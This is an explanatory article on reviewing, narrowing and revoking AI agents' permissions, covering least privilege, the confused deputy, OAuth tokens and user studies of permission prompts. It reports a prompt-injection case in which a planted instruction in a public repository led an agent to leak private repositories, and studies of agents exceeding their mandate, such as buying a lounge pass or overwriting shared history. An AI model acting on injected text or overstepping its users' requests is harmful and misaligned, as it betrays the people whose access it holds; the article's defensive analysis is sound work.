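# Reviewing, narrowing and revoking the permissions of deployed AI agents

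## Least privilege and how AI agents receive access

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through tools. Depending on its setup, it can read a mailbox, query a database, change source code or place an order. Each of these actions needs permission, which people usually give during setup or in the middle of a task. That permission tends to last, so an agent connected to a calendar in March to arrange one meeting may well still have access in October. Reviewing an agent's permissions means finding out what it can currently do, narrowing them means leaving it with fewer, and revoking them means withdrawing them before they would otherwise expire.

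Shared computers in the 1960s already had to control which user could open which file, and phone apps and connected web accounts later brought similar decisions to the general public. Agents rely on the same access-control mechanisms, but their access is harder to plan. A conventional program makes the calls its programmers wrote, so someone can work out beforehand what access it needs. But an agent starts from a goal in ordinary language and chooses its own steps. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) points out that two paths to one goal may use different resources, and that permission for one path does not necessarily cover the other.

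The number of tools that agents can use is also growing. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of 177,436 agent tools in public repositories of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard that agents use to find and call tools. Developers created all of these tools between November 2024 and February 2026, and a growing share take actions.

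### The principle

In 1975 Saltzer and Schroeder set out eight design principles for shared computers in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. One of them, least privilege, is that every program and every user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". They compared it to the military need-to-know rule.

Their main reason was to limit damage, since a program that goes wrong can only harm what it can reach. They added that fewer privileged programs interact with one another, which makes unintended uses of a privilege less likely. They also said that if someone misuses a privilege, investigators have fewer programs to examine.

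Saltzer and Schroeder wrote here of accidents and errors, but the principle also works against attacks, because the limit does not depend on why the program misbehaved. A program without permission to delete a file cannot delete it, whether the cause is a typing mistake, a bug or an intruder. This matters for agents because they are open to prompt injection, in which text in material an agent reads causes it to follow an outsider's instructions. Nobody can be sure in advance that a model will ignore such text, but an operator can be fairly sure that a database will reject a write from an account with read-only access. In its July 2026 guidance, *Least privilege for AI agents*, Microsoft warns against relying on prompts, or on assurances that "the agent will only do X", instead of a hard limit on access.

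Two of the companion principles also matter for agents. "Fail-safe defaults" means that a program starts with no access and receives it only by explicit permission. "Complete mediation" means that the system checks every access, and that designers should be suspicious of any scheme that reuses the result of an earlier check to save effort. Saltzer and Schroeder wrote that breaking any of the eight principles is a sign of possible trouble and a reason to examine the design carefully.

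Least privilege is hard to apply to a general-purpose agent because its job keeps changing. A payroll program does the same job for years, but an agent may summarise a document and then repair a web page an hour later. In *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa (2026) observe that a fixed set of permissions large enough for every task an agent supports will often exceed what any particular task requires. Microsoft describes how this excess builds up in practice. A team gives an agent a broad "Reader" role because that is quick and the first use looks read-only. The team then wants the agent to fix the problems it finds, which requires write access, and grants broader access than it intended without rethinking the role.

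### Permission, grant, credential and effective authority

Parkinson and colleagues separate four things that everyday speech runs together, and the distinctions decide what a revocation actually removes.

A permission is an authorised operation on a particular resource, such as reading the issues of one code repository. Formally it is a pair, the operation and the resource. A grant is the decision that gives an agent one or more permissions. A credential is the token, key or password that lets its holder use them. Effective authority is everything the agent can cause to happen at a given moment, directly or through the credentials and tool servers it can reach. (A tool server is a program that offers tools to the agent and passes its calls on to the service behind them.)

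An agent's effective authority can be much larger than the permissions an administrator would find under its name. Suppose a company grants its agent read access to one calendar, through a tool server that logs in with an administrator's password. Parkinson and colleagues note that a tool server can exercise the full scope of whatever credentials it holds, so if anything can induce the server to use the password's other powers, the agent's effective authority includes them too. Withdrawing a grant may therefore change nothing if a second credential within the agent's reach covers the same operation.

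An agent's tool menu does not fully determine its access either. Zhou and Zhang distinguish a tool's availability, which determines whether the agent can call it, from authorisation, which determines what the agent may do. A coding agent that can run shell commands and read the file containing its token can still use that token after someone removes every tool from the menu.

Permissions also combine, as in Microsoft's example of an agent with access to email, files, a ticketing system and a code repository. Each connection may look low-risk by itself, but together they let the agent correlate data across systems and take actions that nobody authorised as a whole. Parkinson and colleagues consider accurately determining an agent's effective authority an unsolved research problem, because the component that issues credentials can measure only what it has issued. It cannot measure tokens retained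 by tool servers or credentials embedded in tools.

### Access lists and capabilities

A system has to record its grants somewhere, and where it does so largely determines how easily anyone can take them back. The usual starting point is a table known as the access matrix, with a row for each person or program and a column for each resource:

| | Repository A | Payroll file | Calendar |
|---|---|---|---|
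| Ana | read, write | none | read, write |
| Coding agent | read | none | none |
| Payroll program | none | read, write | none |

In *Capability Myths Demolished*, Miller, Yee and Shapiro (2003) distinguish two designs using a table of permissions with a row for each program and a column for each resource. An access control list is a column stored with its resource. For example, a payroll file carries the names of everyone who may open it. In a capability system, each program holds its own row as a set of capabilities. Saltzer and Schroeder define a capability as an unforgeable ticket that serves as proof of the right to use the object it names.

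The owner of the payroll file can revoke access simply by deleting a name from the list, and later attempts to open the file under that name fail. A reviewer can also read the list to see who can open the file. However, Saltzer and Schroeder note that a system may save time by copying the result of a check into fast memory inside the processor, and a change to the list does not affect copies already there unless the system clears them.

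Capabilities are harder to take back. In Saltzer and Schroeder's example, Doe gives Smith a capability to read a segment of memory, then realises that it contains confidential information. Smith has stored his copy of the capability where Doe cannot find it. Doe can destroy the segment, but that also cuts off every other user who relies on it. Smith may also have given copies to others without Doe's knowledge, and Doe would have to search the entire system to list everyone who can now access the segment.

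Access can be made revocable by putting a removable link between the holder of a capability and the resource. Saltzer and Schroeder credit the idea to Redell, and Miller and colleagues show how it works with small programs called forwarders. Suppose Alice wants to give Bob access to Carol, who stands for some resource. She makes a linked pair of forwarders, gives Bob the front one and keeps control of the back one. Bob's messages pass through both to reach Carol. To revoke his access, Alice has the back forwarder drop its link. Bob still holds his capability, but neither it nor any copy he has passed to Ted works any longer. Alice must set up the forwarders before she shares access. Saltzer and Schroeder thought indirection provided a systematic way to revoke access if people used it systematically, but helped only slightly in finding out who holds which capabilities.

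In *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, Rajani, Garg and Rezk proved in a formal model that access control lists and capabilities are fundamentally different. Many computer scientists had long regarded them as two views of the same table, but Miller and colleagues had earlier argued that this overlooks how the table changes over time.

Agents now use both kinds of credential. An agent's entry in a company directory works like a name on a list. An API key, the long password by which one program identifies itself to another, is more like Smith's ticket, since it works for whoever presents it and its issuer cannot find the copies. Tokens issued through a consent screen fall in between. The agent holds them like tickets, but the service that issued them can stop accepting them, after a delay that depends on their lifetime and on how the service checks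 them.

### The confused deputy

A program can do something that none of the people who granted its permissions wanted, even if each permission was granted for a sensible reason. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes a case at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers could run a compiler, a program that translates source code, and name a file to receive its debugging output. Tymshare also wanted the compiler to record statistics about its use. It kept the statistics file in the compiler's directory, SYSX, which also held the company's billing file, and gave the compiler permission to write to files in that directory.

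A customer who had no right to write to the billing file learned its name and gave it to the compiler as the destination for debugging output. The operating system checked the compiler's permission, which covered the file, and allowed the write, so Tymshare lost its billing information.

Hardy attributed the problem to the compiler having authority from both Tymshare and the customer who ran it, with no way to specify which to use for a given file. He found the obvious fixes inadequate. The compiler could check for the billing file's name and refuse to write to it, but SYSX contained other sensitive files. It could refuse to write to anything in SYSX, but some people had legitimate reasons to send output there. Tymshare did add a command that let a program choose between its two sources of authority, but soon found applications that needed more than two. Hardy proposed using capabilities.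 The customer would give the compiler a capability for the output file instead of its name, and a customer with no right to the billing file would have no capability for it.

Least privilege would have helped only partly, because narrow permissions limit what a confused deputy can damage but don't prevent the confusion. The compiler needed to write to one file but had permission for a whole directory. If Tymshare had confined it to the statistics file, the billing records would have survived, but a customer could still have ruined the statistics by naming that file. Hardy makes this point in an aside.

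Surapani and colleagues treat prompt injection as a variant of the same problem. An agent with permission to read an inbox can also receive instructions from strangers through it. When the agent follows one, it uses the user's authority on the stranger's behalf. Hardy's remedy probably works less well here. The compiler had fixed code that wrote statistics in one place and debugging output in another, so its programmers could attach the right capability to each. An agent's model receives both the user's request and the stranger's message as text, then selects which credential to use for each action. An attacker who influences that selection doesn't need to forge a credential, because the agent already holds valid ones.

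### Who is involved

Five parties have a stake in an agent's permissions. The user gives the agent its tasks. The operator is the organisation that deploys the agent and sets its permissions. The agent developer writes the program and so decides what it can request and what it stores. The resource owner controls the repository, mailbox or database that the agent wants to use. The fifth party is the people whose data the agent reaches, who may have no dealings with it.

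When a letting agency's staff use an agent to sort email from tenants, the employee at the keyboard is the user, the agency is the operator and owns the mailbox, and a software company is the developer. The tenants, and any neighbour or doctor they mention, are the people whose data the agent reaches. Surapani and colleagues instead arrange the parties in five layers: human users or data subjects, the operator, the main agent, its sub-agents, and the tools. Their top layer groups the employee with the tenants as the source of legitimate authority. It is better to separate them when considering consent, because the employee can at least decline to use the agent, while the tenants have made no decision about it. This problem grows when an organisation consents for everyone.

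One person can fill several of these roles. A programmer who runs a coding assistant on her own repositories is the user, operator and owner, though those repositories will also contain other people's names and comments.

### How an agent gets access

#### A consent screen

The screen that appears when somebody connects one online account to another usually comes from OAuth, a standard for giving an outside program limited access to an account without giving it the password. Hardt (2012) edited the standard, *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework*, for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which maintains many internet standards. *The OAuth 2.1 Authorization Framework* (IETF, 2021), a draft successor, uses the example of a person who lets a printing service fetch photos from a photo-sharing site. If an agent takes the place of the printing service, the procedure runs roughly as follows.

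1. The agent program calls the service without a token, and the service refuses. Under the July 2026 release of the Model Context Protocol (2026), the refusal should include the scopes that the request requires, and the specification gives least privilege as the reason. A scope is the label on a token that fixes which operations or data it covers.
2. The agent program sends the user's browser to the service's authorisation server, together with the scopes it wants.
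3. The user signs in there, sees the consent screen and approves or refuses. The agent program never handles the password.
4. The authorisation server issues an access token, often with a refresh token beside it.
5. The agent program attaches the access token to each call, and the service compares the call with the token's scopes.

The program uses the access token to gain access, and this token commonly expires soon. The refresh token lets the program collect a new access token without another consent screen, so a single approval can provide access for a long time. This is useful for agents because their tasks can run for hours or days. The Agentic AI Foundation, the industry body that hosts MCP, says the July 2026 release clarifies how programs can request refresh tokens and how they can ask for further access partway through a task.

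Permissions accumulate as an agent requests more access. The draft Model Context Protocol specification advises a program requesting new scopes to list the ones it already has as well, so that it does not lose permissions it needs for other operations. This is sensible engineering, but it works against least privilege. An agent that needed to read at nine and to write at ten will still hold both permissions at eleven, when it may need neither.

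This is delegated access, meaning that the agent acts with permissions derived from a particular user's account and cannot exceed that user's own rights. The user can normally see the connection in the service's account settings and withdraw it there. The service can also end it, as can an administrator if the account belongs to an employer. People whose messages or files the agent reads do not see the connection.

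#### An identity of the agent's own

OAuth also allows a program to obtain access on its own behalf. The agent then has its own account, called an agent identity, and an administrator assigns it a role, which is a named set of permissions. Microsoft recommends a separate identity for each agent, with a written purpose and a named person responsible for it. Its argument is largely about accountability. If nobody has decided whether an agent acts as itself, as its user or as some mixture, investigators may be able to tell from the logs which tool ran, but not who authorised the action or under what role.

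An agent with its own identity is no longer limited to the user's rights. If the agent's role includes access to the salary database, an employee without that access may be able to obtain salaries by asking the agent. This is the same confused deputy problem as with Hardy's compiler. The operator therefore has to check the user's rights as well as the agent's. Administrators can see the identity and its role in the company directory, and they can narrow the role or disable the account. Users typically can do neither, and may not know what the role contains.

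#### A copied key

Many agents get access more crudely, through an API key that someone creates in a service's settings and pastes into the agent's configuration. No consent screen names the agent, and the service can't reliably tell it apart from anything else that uses the same key.

The key's creator and the service's administrators can usually see that the key exists and delete it at the service, but nobody can see where all the copies are. Removing the key from one agent's configuration leaves every other copy working, while deleting it at the service disables them all at once, including any used for other jobs, such as a nightly backup set up two years earlier. Microsoft warns that sharing secrets among several agents erases accountability and makes revocation slow and incomplete, and Doe and Smith had much the same problem in 1975.

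#### A stored approval

Agent programs often ask the user to confirm a sensitive step before taking it. Zhou and Zhang distinguish this approval from the grant, which delegates authority to the agent under stated conditions. The approval is an explicit confirmation that permits one sensitive operation or extends the grant. To avoid asking the same question repeatedly, a program may save the answer. Zhou and Zhang describe systems in which users set reusable decisions to allow an action, ask about it or deny it.

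When the agent already holds the necessary credential, a saved "allow" lets it use an existing permission without asking first, but gives it no new permission at the service. The approval is stored in the agent program's own settings, where the user can find and delete it if the developer has provided a way. An operator who manages the program centrally may be able to override it, but the service has no record of it. The user can therefore easily remove either the token or the approval and leave the other in place. If the user revokes only the token, the approval will apply again as soon as somebody connects a new token. If the user deletes only the approval, the agent has to ask again but can reach as much as before. Saltzer and Schroeder told designers to distrust remembered checks of this kind.

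#### Authority passed to a sub-agent

An agent may delegate parts of its task to other agents. A sub-agent can use the parent's credential or have its own, and Surapani and colleagues warn that it may also bring separate memories and hidden prompts, which create more opportunities for authority to drift. Some designs limit this with tokens whose permissions can only be narrowed. Each holder can add restrictions before passing a token on, and cryptography prevents anyone from removing them. Other designs keep credentials away from agents by having an intermediary hold them, check each request and make the call itself.

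The user commonly sees only the parent agent and its final answer. The operator can see the chain of delegation if it has logged each hand-over. Cancelling the parent's credential also stops a sub-agent that uses it, but a sub-agent with its own credential has to be revoked separately. Zhou and Zhang note that a delegated agent can carry on after its parent has changed the plan. They also describe VERA, a system that records delegations as a graph and can revoke single links in it. In VERA, an agent shared by several others keeps its access as long as one independent path of authorisation remains. This protects the other tasks that rely on the agent, but it means that cutting one link may not stop it.

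### A token with forty tools

Parkinson and colleagues give an example of how far an agent's access can exceed what its task needs. A programmer connects a coding assistant to GitHub, where many developers keep their code, through GitHub's own MCP server. She authenticates with a classic personal access token that she created by hand and pasted in, with the "repo" scope. By their count, this gives the assistant about 40 tools, 16 of which can write, in every repository she can access. She then asks for a summary of the open issues in one repository, a task that needs two read-only tools on that repository.

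If she has access to 50 repositories, as the user does in their later simulation, counting each tool-repository pair gives a rough measure of what is left over.

| | Tool and repository combinations | Of which can write |
|---|---|---|
| What the task needs | 2 | 0 |
| Classic token with the "repo" scope | about 2,000 | about 800 |
| Token restricted to reading that one repository | about 24 | 0 |

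The count is rough because some tools do not belong to any single repository and she may not have write access to all fifty. The larger figures are therefore closer to upper limits, but the classic token still gives the assistant roughly a thousand times the access it needs.

This excess has already proved exploitable. Parkinson and colleagues cite a 2025 report by the security firm Invariant Labs, in which a malicious instruction in a public repository led an agent to read its user's private repositories and publish what it found. The attack required text from a stranger, access to private material and a way to send that material out, a combination the writer Simon Willison calls the "lethal trifecta". A classic token supplies all three, even though each tool seems ordinary on its own.

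GitHub also offers fine-grained tokens, and Parkinson and colleagues conclude that one restricted to read access on the single repository would have prevented the attack. That seems right, since an assistant following the injected instruction could not have read any other repository or published anything on GitHub. If the token covers everything readable in the repository, though, the assistant still has about 22 reading tools it doesn't need. The token also keeps working after the assistant delivers the summary, until it expires or someone deletes it, and the assistant may hold other credentials unrelated to GitHub.

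The harder problem comes when the programmer next asks the assistant to fix a failing build, which requires writing code. The task after that may involve a different repository. If she keeps to narrow tokens, she has to issue or widen one each time. Parkinson and colleagues expect people in that position to approve broad increases in access so they can get on with their work. With the classic token, she decides once and isn't interrupted again, which is probably why she chose it.

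## How users review and withdraw permissions

A programmer who created a classic token on GitHub's site can find it there again, but many people who want to withdraw an app's or agent's access first have to work out where they granted it. The likely places are the phone's settings, the account that holds the data and the agent program's own settings. Changing one usually doesn't change the other two.

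### Where the controls are

A phone app must go through the operating system to reach the camera, contacts or location, so the user can cut off one of these and keep the app. Android did not always allow this. *Android Permissions* (Felt, Ha and colleagues, 2012) describes how users saw an app's permissions on the last page before installation and could only accept them all or cancel. *Your Location has been Shared 5,398 Times!* (Almuhimedi, Schaub and colleagues, 2015) reports that Google later built a permission manager called AppOps into Android 4.3, but hid it so that users needed another app to open it, and then made it inaccessible in version 4.4.2. Android and iOS now both have a switch for each main kind of data in their ordinary settings, along with a dashboard showing which apps have recently used the location, camera or microphone.

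An online account has a connected-apps page that lists the outside programs with access to it. *Security and Privacy Perceptions of Third-Party Application Access for Google Accounts* (Balash, Wu and colleagues, 2021) examined Google's version, then called "Apps with access to your account", where a user could remove an app's access. The paper recommended that Google also show recent use and let people control individual permissions.

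An agent program has its own permission settings. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, users can write rules that allow an action, deny it or require the user's approval. The rules can refer to tools, commands, file paths, websites or MCP servers, as Yan (2026) notes in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*. Users also choose a mode. They can approve actions one by one, skip permission checks altogether, or use "auto mode", in which a classifier (a model that judges each proposed action) does most of the approving. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced auto mode as the default for new sessions on individual and team plans from 14 August, unless the user had chosen another mode.

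Auto mode suspends very broad rules, such as one that allows any Python program, because they would let commands bypass the classifier. The rules stay in the settings file and apply again as soon as the user switches to another mode, so a user who wants to remove one permanently has to delete it.

A rule can also cover more than its wording suggests. Li, Khabra and colleagues (2026), in *Options, Not Clicks*, describe a user who always allows a file-search tool in one project folder. The rule applies only when the agent is working in that folder, but the tool can then search the user's entire home directory. They also point out that MCP requires the agent program to get consent before it calls a tool, but defines no way to revoke a permission. Each developer therefore has to decide how users can revoke one.

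### Deleting, disconnecting, narrowing and erasing

Suppose a woman installs an assistant on her phone to arrange meetings and connects it to the calendar and mail in her online account. When she no longer wants it, she can do four things.

| What she does | What it ends | What it can leave |
|---|---|---|
| Deletes the app | The program on her phone and its access to the phone's contacts, camera and location | The developer's tokens for her calendar and mail |
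| Disconnects the account | The developer's ability to use those tokens, sometimes after a delay | The app on her phone, and any key she pasted in separately |
| Removes one scope, such as mail | New access to her mail | Access to her calendar |
| Has the copied data deleted | The developer's copies, if it carries out the request | The app's access, which it can use to copy the data again |

If the developer keeps the refresh token on its own server, that server can still read her mail after she deletes the app, even though deleting it is the easiest of these options and probably feels the most final.

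If she likes the scheduling and objects only to the mail access, she may prefer to remove just that scope, but this has been the hardest option to carry out. Google proposed finer-grained consent in 2018, but Balash and colleagues found in September 2021 that popular services such as Dropbox and Zoom still made users grant every requested permission or none. She has to disconnect such an app completely and can reconnect it only on the same terms.

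None of the first three acts affects what the assistant has already read. Zhou and Zhang note that a cached result can remain after access to its source is lost. The same applies to an agent's context, the text its model is working from. In Parkinson and colleagues' proposed scheme, a session that has read sensitive data therefore counts as holding it until someone discards the whole context, even if the permission to read it ended earlier.

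The order also matters a little. It makes sense to disconnect the account first so that the copying stops, then request deletion while the app still offers a way to do so, and remove the app last.

### What people notice on their phones

People can only review a permission they know about. Felt and colleagues surveyed 308 Android users online in September 2011 and interviewed 25 others in person the following month. In the survey, 17.5% said they had looked at permissions when they last installed an app. People tend to overstate their caution in surveys, so Felt and colleagues also asked the interviewees to find and install a coupon app on their own phones, without mentioning security. Of the 24 whose behaviour they could classify, four looked at the permissions, ten knew about them but did not look, and ten did not know that permissions were listed.

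Users who looked at permissions did not always understand them. Of the 302 survey respondents who answered all three questions about what a permission allowed, only eight got them all right. An answer counted as right only if it included every correct choice and no wrong one, and about half of all answers included at least one correct choice. Android's wording probably caused some of the mistakes. Android listed the permission to make phone calls under the heading "Services that cost you money", and almost as many respondents thought the app could charge their credit card as knew it could place calls.

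Three of the interview participants said they used to read permissions but had stopped. One had gradually stopped worrying about location permissions because so many apps asked for them. But a fifth of the participants could describe a specific time when permissions had led them to cancel an installation, so the warnings did work for some people.

An installation screen also cannot show what an app will do later. For *Android Permissions Remystified* (2015), Wijesekera, Baokar and colleagues gave 36 people modified Android phones to use as their own for a week. They logged each time an app used a permission, and recorded 27 million requests. The app was not visible to the user in about 75% of cases, and the screen was off in 60%.

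When participants returned the phones, the researchers showed them screenshots from moments when an app had requested something sensitive, and asked whether they would have blocked the request. Thirty of the 36 would have blocked at least one request, and together they would have blocked 149 of 423, or 35%. In just over half of those cases, they thought the request was unrelated to the app's purpose. One participant did not know why an alarm clock needed his or her location.

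A phone could not ask its user about every such request, because apps checked the most sensitive permissions about once every 20 seconds. If it asked only the first time, a user might agree to share her location while looking at a map and not expect the app to keep collecting it overnight. *The Feasibility of Dynamically Granted Permissions* (2017) proposed that the phone allow requests it classified as appropriate, deny those it classified as inappropriate, and ask the user only when it could not classify a request.

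The 35% figure reflects what people would block if blocking had no drawbacks. In practice, an app may stop working. Wijesekera and colleagues cite AppFence, an earlier system built by Hornyack and colleagues that let users deny data to an app or feed it false data. It broke the functionality of a third of the apps tested. Someone whose app fails after she changes a setting will be tempted to change it back, and she may not be able to tell whether the app needs the data or its developer never planned for a refusal. Users have more reason to try removing a permission if the app can still do part of its job without it.

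Reminders can bring people back to settings they have left alone. Almuhimedi and colleagues ran a 22-day study in 2014 with 23 people on their own Android phones. For the first week they only recorded what the apps did. In the second they gave participants AppOps, a permission manager, and for the last eight days they added a daily message about how many apps had used data such as the participant's location, and how many times. After the messages began, 95% of participants reassessed their permissions, and 58% of them restricted some further, although they had had the controls for a week.

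The study's design leaves some doubt about why the reminders worked. The message highlighted a button labelled "Let me change my settings", while the button for doing nothing read "Keep sharing my location". The message also opened AppOps directly, so people didn't have to look for it. Because the study had no separate control group and showed reminders for eight days, it does not show how much the access counts contributed or whether people would still respond after a year of reminders.

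### Apps connected to an account

Outside apps connected to an online account are a closer parallel to agents, because they hold tokens and run elsewhere. Balash and colleagues surveyed 432 Google users in spring 2021, and 52% remembered giving an outside app access to their account. They then asked eligible participants to return and install a browser extension that read their connected-apps page. Among the 214 who returned, 67% had at least one such app connected, and 79% said they rarely or never reviewed them.

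Participants worried more about apps seeing personal details such as their email address than about apps with access to their calendars, messages or stored files, even though that access would reveal far more. The researchers suggest that people trusted the apps because they trusted Google, and some participants wrote that they believed Google was vetting the access. An employee who connects a work account on that assumption also exposes colleagues' and clients' data.

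The extension showed participants their own connections and asked which they would keep. The researchers estimated that people were about six times as likely to keep an app if they had used it recently, and also about six times as likely if they thought it beneficial. People were 5.8 times as likely to want an app removed if they wanted to change which data it could access. Some may have been willing to keep the app with less access but chose removal because the page offered nothing in between, though distrust of an app could also lead someone to want both changes.

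After seeing their connections, 95% of participants wanted a reminder to review them at least once a year. Balash and colleagues warn that such intentions, stated just after looking at the list, may be an upper limit on what people would actually do. They also suggest that Google could revoke access after a period of disuse, which would rely less on users remembering to review it.

### Approving an agent's actions one at a time

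Agents bring back permission prompts in much larger numbers, since a coding agent may want to run dozens of commands in an afternoon. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of Claude Code's prompts. It calls the likely result "approval fatigue", meaning people stop paying close attention to what they approve. In August 2026 Anthropic put the acceptance figure at 97%.

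A high approval rate does not by itself show fatigue, because most of the requests may be sound. Suppose a share *p* of requests deserve refusal, and a user approves a share *g* of the good ones and *b* of the bad ones. Her approval rate is (1 − *p*)*g* + *pb*, and we cannot work out all three quantities from that rate alone. If 70 requests in 1,000 are bad and she refuses exactly those, she approves 93%. If only ten are bad and she refuses 70 requests at random, she also approves 93%, including about nine of the ten bad ones.

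Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, compared with 3% of permission prompts. The gap shows that users are willing to say no, but it is weak evidence of how many prompts they should have refused, because a developer may reject a safe plan when she prefers a different approach.

To measure attention, researchers have to plant requests they know are bad and count how many people refuse them. They also need to count refusals of good requests, since someone who refuses everything would catch every bad one. Varying when the bad request appears helps too, because fatigue should make people worse at spotting bad requests as the prompts add up.

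Anthropic ran a test of this sort with 1,053 paid testers on a coding task. Partway through each session, the text of one prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, which could not run. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. They refused about 17% of the commands that came early in a session and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands.

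This is much better evidence of inattention than the approval rate. The decline over a session is consistent with fatigue, although testers who reached 50 prompts may have been faster clickers from the start. Testers worked in a test environment where none of their own code was at risk, which probably made them less careful than they would be at work, but knowing that someone was evaluating them may have made them more careful. Anthropic ran the comparison to support a change to its own product, so an independent repetition would be valuable.

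The classifier also does less well on subtler cases. Anthropic had earlier tested auto mode on 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what its user wanted, and the classifier let 17% through. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but treated something the user had said as consent. For example, one user had asked for a tidy-up but had not mentioned overwriting shared history. Anthropic concedes that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for users who carefully review every action.

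Many users had stopped seeing some of the prompts. According to Anthropic, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version in June 2026 had written a rule allowing some shell commands to run without asking. Anthropic also says that 5% allowed any shell command and another 43% allowed interpreters such as Python, though it is unclear whether these are shares of all users or of those with a rule. An interpreter runs whatever program it receives, so allowing one is nearly the same as allowing every command. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off. The 97% therefore covers only the prompts that users still saw, and leaves out people who had turned prompts off entirely.

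### Rules that users can reuse

If people tire of prompts, they could decide in advance what an agent may do. Yan tested this with 113 people from outside the software industry, who supervised a simulated agent through a day of email, travel and errands. Seven of the agent's 18 attempted actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading bank transactions or buying a $25 lounge pass. One group approved or refused every action. In another, a model let some actions through and passed the rest to the participant. In the last group, each participant set four rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data.

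| | Decided every action | Model passed on some actions | Wrote rules first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Unrequested actions blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Approval rate when asked about an unrequested action | 40% | 46% | 67% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |

The rule-writers blocked the least. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed most decisions until the agent acted, and then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions they saw. After Yan corrected for multiple comparisons, only the difference from the group that decided everything remained statistically significant, not the difference from the model-assisted group. Yan also recruited some of the rule-writers after random assignment had ended, which somewhat weakens the comparison.

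Part of the gap in approval rates arises because ten people chose "never" for private data, so the more cautious participants saw no prompts about it. That cannot explain the gap in overall blocking, which includes those automatic refusals. Perhaps people who had just written rules felt they had already dealt with the risk.

Some approvals may not have been mistakes. Yan counted a call to the airport to confirm a flight as overreach because nobody had asked for it, but 30 of the 34 people who decided on every action approved it. They may have welcomed the suggestion. That explanation is less convincing for the private messages, which 12 of those 34 let the agent read, compared with 17 of the 23 rule-writers who received the prompt.

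In Yan's study, participants who decided every action refused 60% of the unrequested ones, while Anthropic's testers refused 13.6% of plainly dangerous commands. Yan's participants had only 18 decisions to make, and each action was described in everyday words, with any recipient or amount stated. Anthropic's testers were reading commands in the middle of a programming job. The studies differ in too many ways to isolate a cause, but they suggest that attention depends heavily on the number and wording of prompts.

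Software can also predict how users would answer permission requests. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025) draws on a user study of what influences people's permission decisions to inform the design of automated permission management. Li and colleagues object that predictions cannot guarantee that an agent stays within its limits. They built Conleash, a program that sits between an agent and its tools and turns each approval into a narrow rule.

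Conleash describes every tool call in four parts: where the data comes from, where it goes, how sensitive it is, and what the call does, such as reading or deleting. A call proceeds without a prompt only if an earlier approval covers all four parts. For example, when an agent tries to search for prices in a sales folder, the user can allow the search in the current file or throughout the folder. If she picks the folder, later searches there go ahead, but a search of her home directory brings a new prompt. She can also permanently prohibit an action, such as sending files from outside the project to external recipients, by describing it in ordinary language. Conleash turns the prohibition into a rule that no later approval can override.

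Li and colleagues replayed 50 real sessions from six developers, in which they had identified 291 calls that went beyond what the user had previously approved. Conleash caught 278 of them, and Claude Code's auto mode caught six. As they acknowledge, auto mode checks whether an action is dangerous in itself, not whether it exceeds an earlier approval, so it was not designed to catch most of these calls. They also used Conleash's own definition of a boundary to identify the 291 calls, which favours Conleash.

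Sixteen people who already used AI agents tried both Conleash and an ordinary interface, where "Always Allow" covered everything a tool could do. Thirteen said they normally chose "Always Allow" just to dismiss prompts, and only three said they read prompts carefully. With Conleash, 46.3% of their decisions were lasting but limited approvals. With the ordinary interface, they chose "Always Allow" 13.3% of the time. Fifteen preferred Conleash. The participants also wrote 48 prohibitions, and Conleash enforced 45 of them. The other three, such as "don't touch my photos", were too vague for it to interpret.

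These results suggest that people will commit to a lasting rule if it is narrow enough and appears when they can see what it is for. Yan's participants had to decide about all spending or all deletion in advance, which may be why so many chose "ask". But a higher rate of "Always Allow" does not by itself make an agent safer, and Li and colleagues did not measure how often participants would have refused a harmful request. Conleash cannot set a time limit such as "allow for today", so a rule for one folder stays in force after the job that prompted it unless someone removes it. The study did not bring participants back weeks later to see whether they would remove such rules.

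## Finding unused permissions from activity records

Cloud services record many of the calls they receive. Administrators can use these records to find permissions that an account holds but doesn't use, rather than relying on anyone to remember old permissions.

### Comparing permissions held with permissions used

An administrator can follow the whole procedure by hand for one agent. With hundreds of accounts, a tool usually does the first three steps.

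1. List the permissions the agent holds.
2. List those it used in some past window, such as the last 90 days.
3. Subtract the second list from the first to get the unused permissions.
4. Test how the agent works without them, ideally on a copy of the system.
5. Remove them.
6. Watch the logs for refused calls, and restore anything the agent turns out to need.

The excess ratio is the fraction of an account's permissions that it did not use in the window, or (*h* − *u*)/*h* for an account that holds *h* permissions and used *u* of them. Google Cloud's *Overview of role recommendations* gives the example of a service account (an account for a program) with the broad "Editor" role. It held 5,069 permissions and used four of them in 90 days, so its excess ratio was 5,065/5,069, or 99.9%.

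The ratio counts every permission equally, although permission to delete a database matters far more than permission to see its name. It also depends on how finely the system describes access. Google's example counts operations, such as reading a stored file, but doesn't count each file separately. An account that can read a million files and reads one has used that permission, so its excess ratio can be zero even though it can access far more data than it needs.

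### How the AWS and Google tools work

Amazon Web Services (AWS) offers a tool called Identity and Access Management (IAM) Access Analyzer. An administrator chooses a tracking period, which is 90 days by default. According to AWS's *IAM Access Analyzer findings*, the tool then reports inactive roles, unused passwords and access keys, and permissions that active roles have not used.

AWS's IAM Access Analyzer can also draft narrower versions of policies, the documents that list what an account may do. *Refine unused access using IAM Access Analyzer recommendations* describes a role with three policies. The role never used the first, which gave read-only access to AWS's service for running AI models, so the tool recommends detaching it. The second allowed every file-storage action whose name begins with "Get" or "List", and the tool's new version replaces these wildcards with narrower permissions.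 The third allowed four actions, and the new version keeps only the two that the role had used, along with an existing restriction on network addresses. The administrator can compare each old policy with its replacement before making the change.

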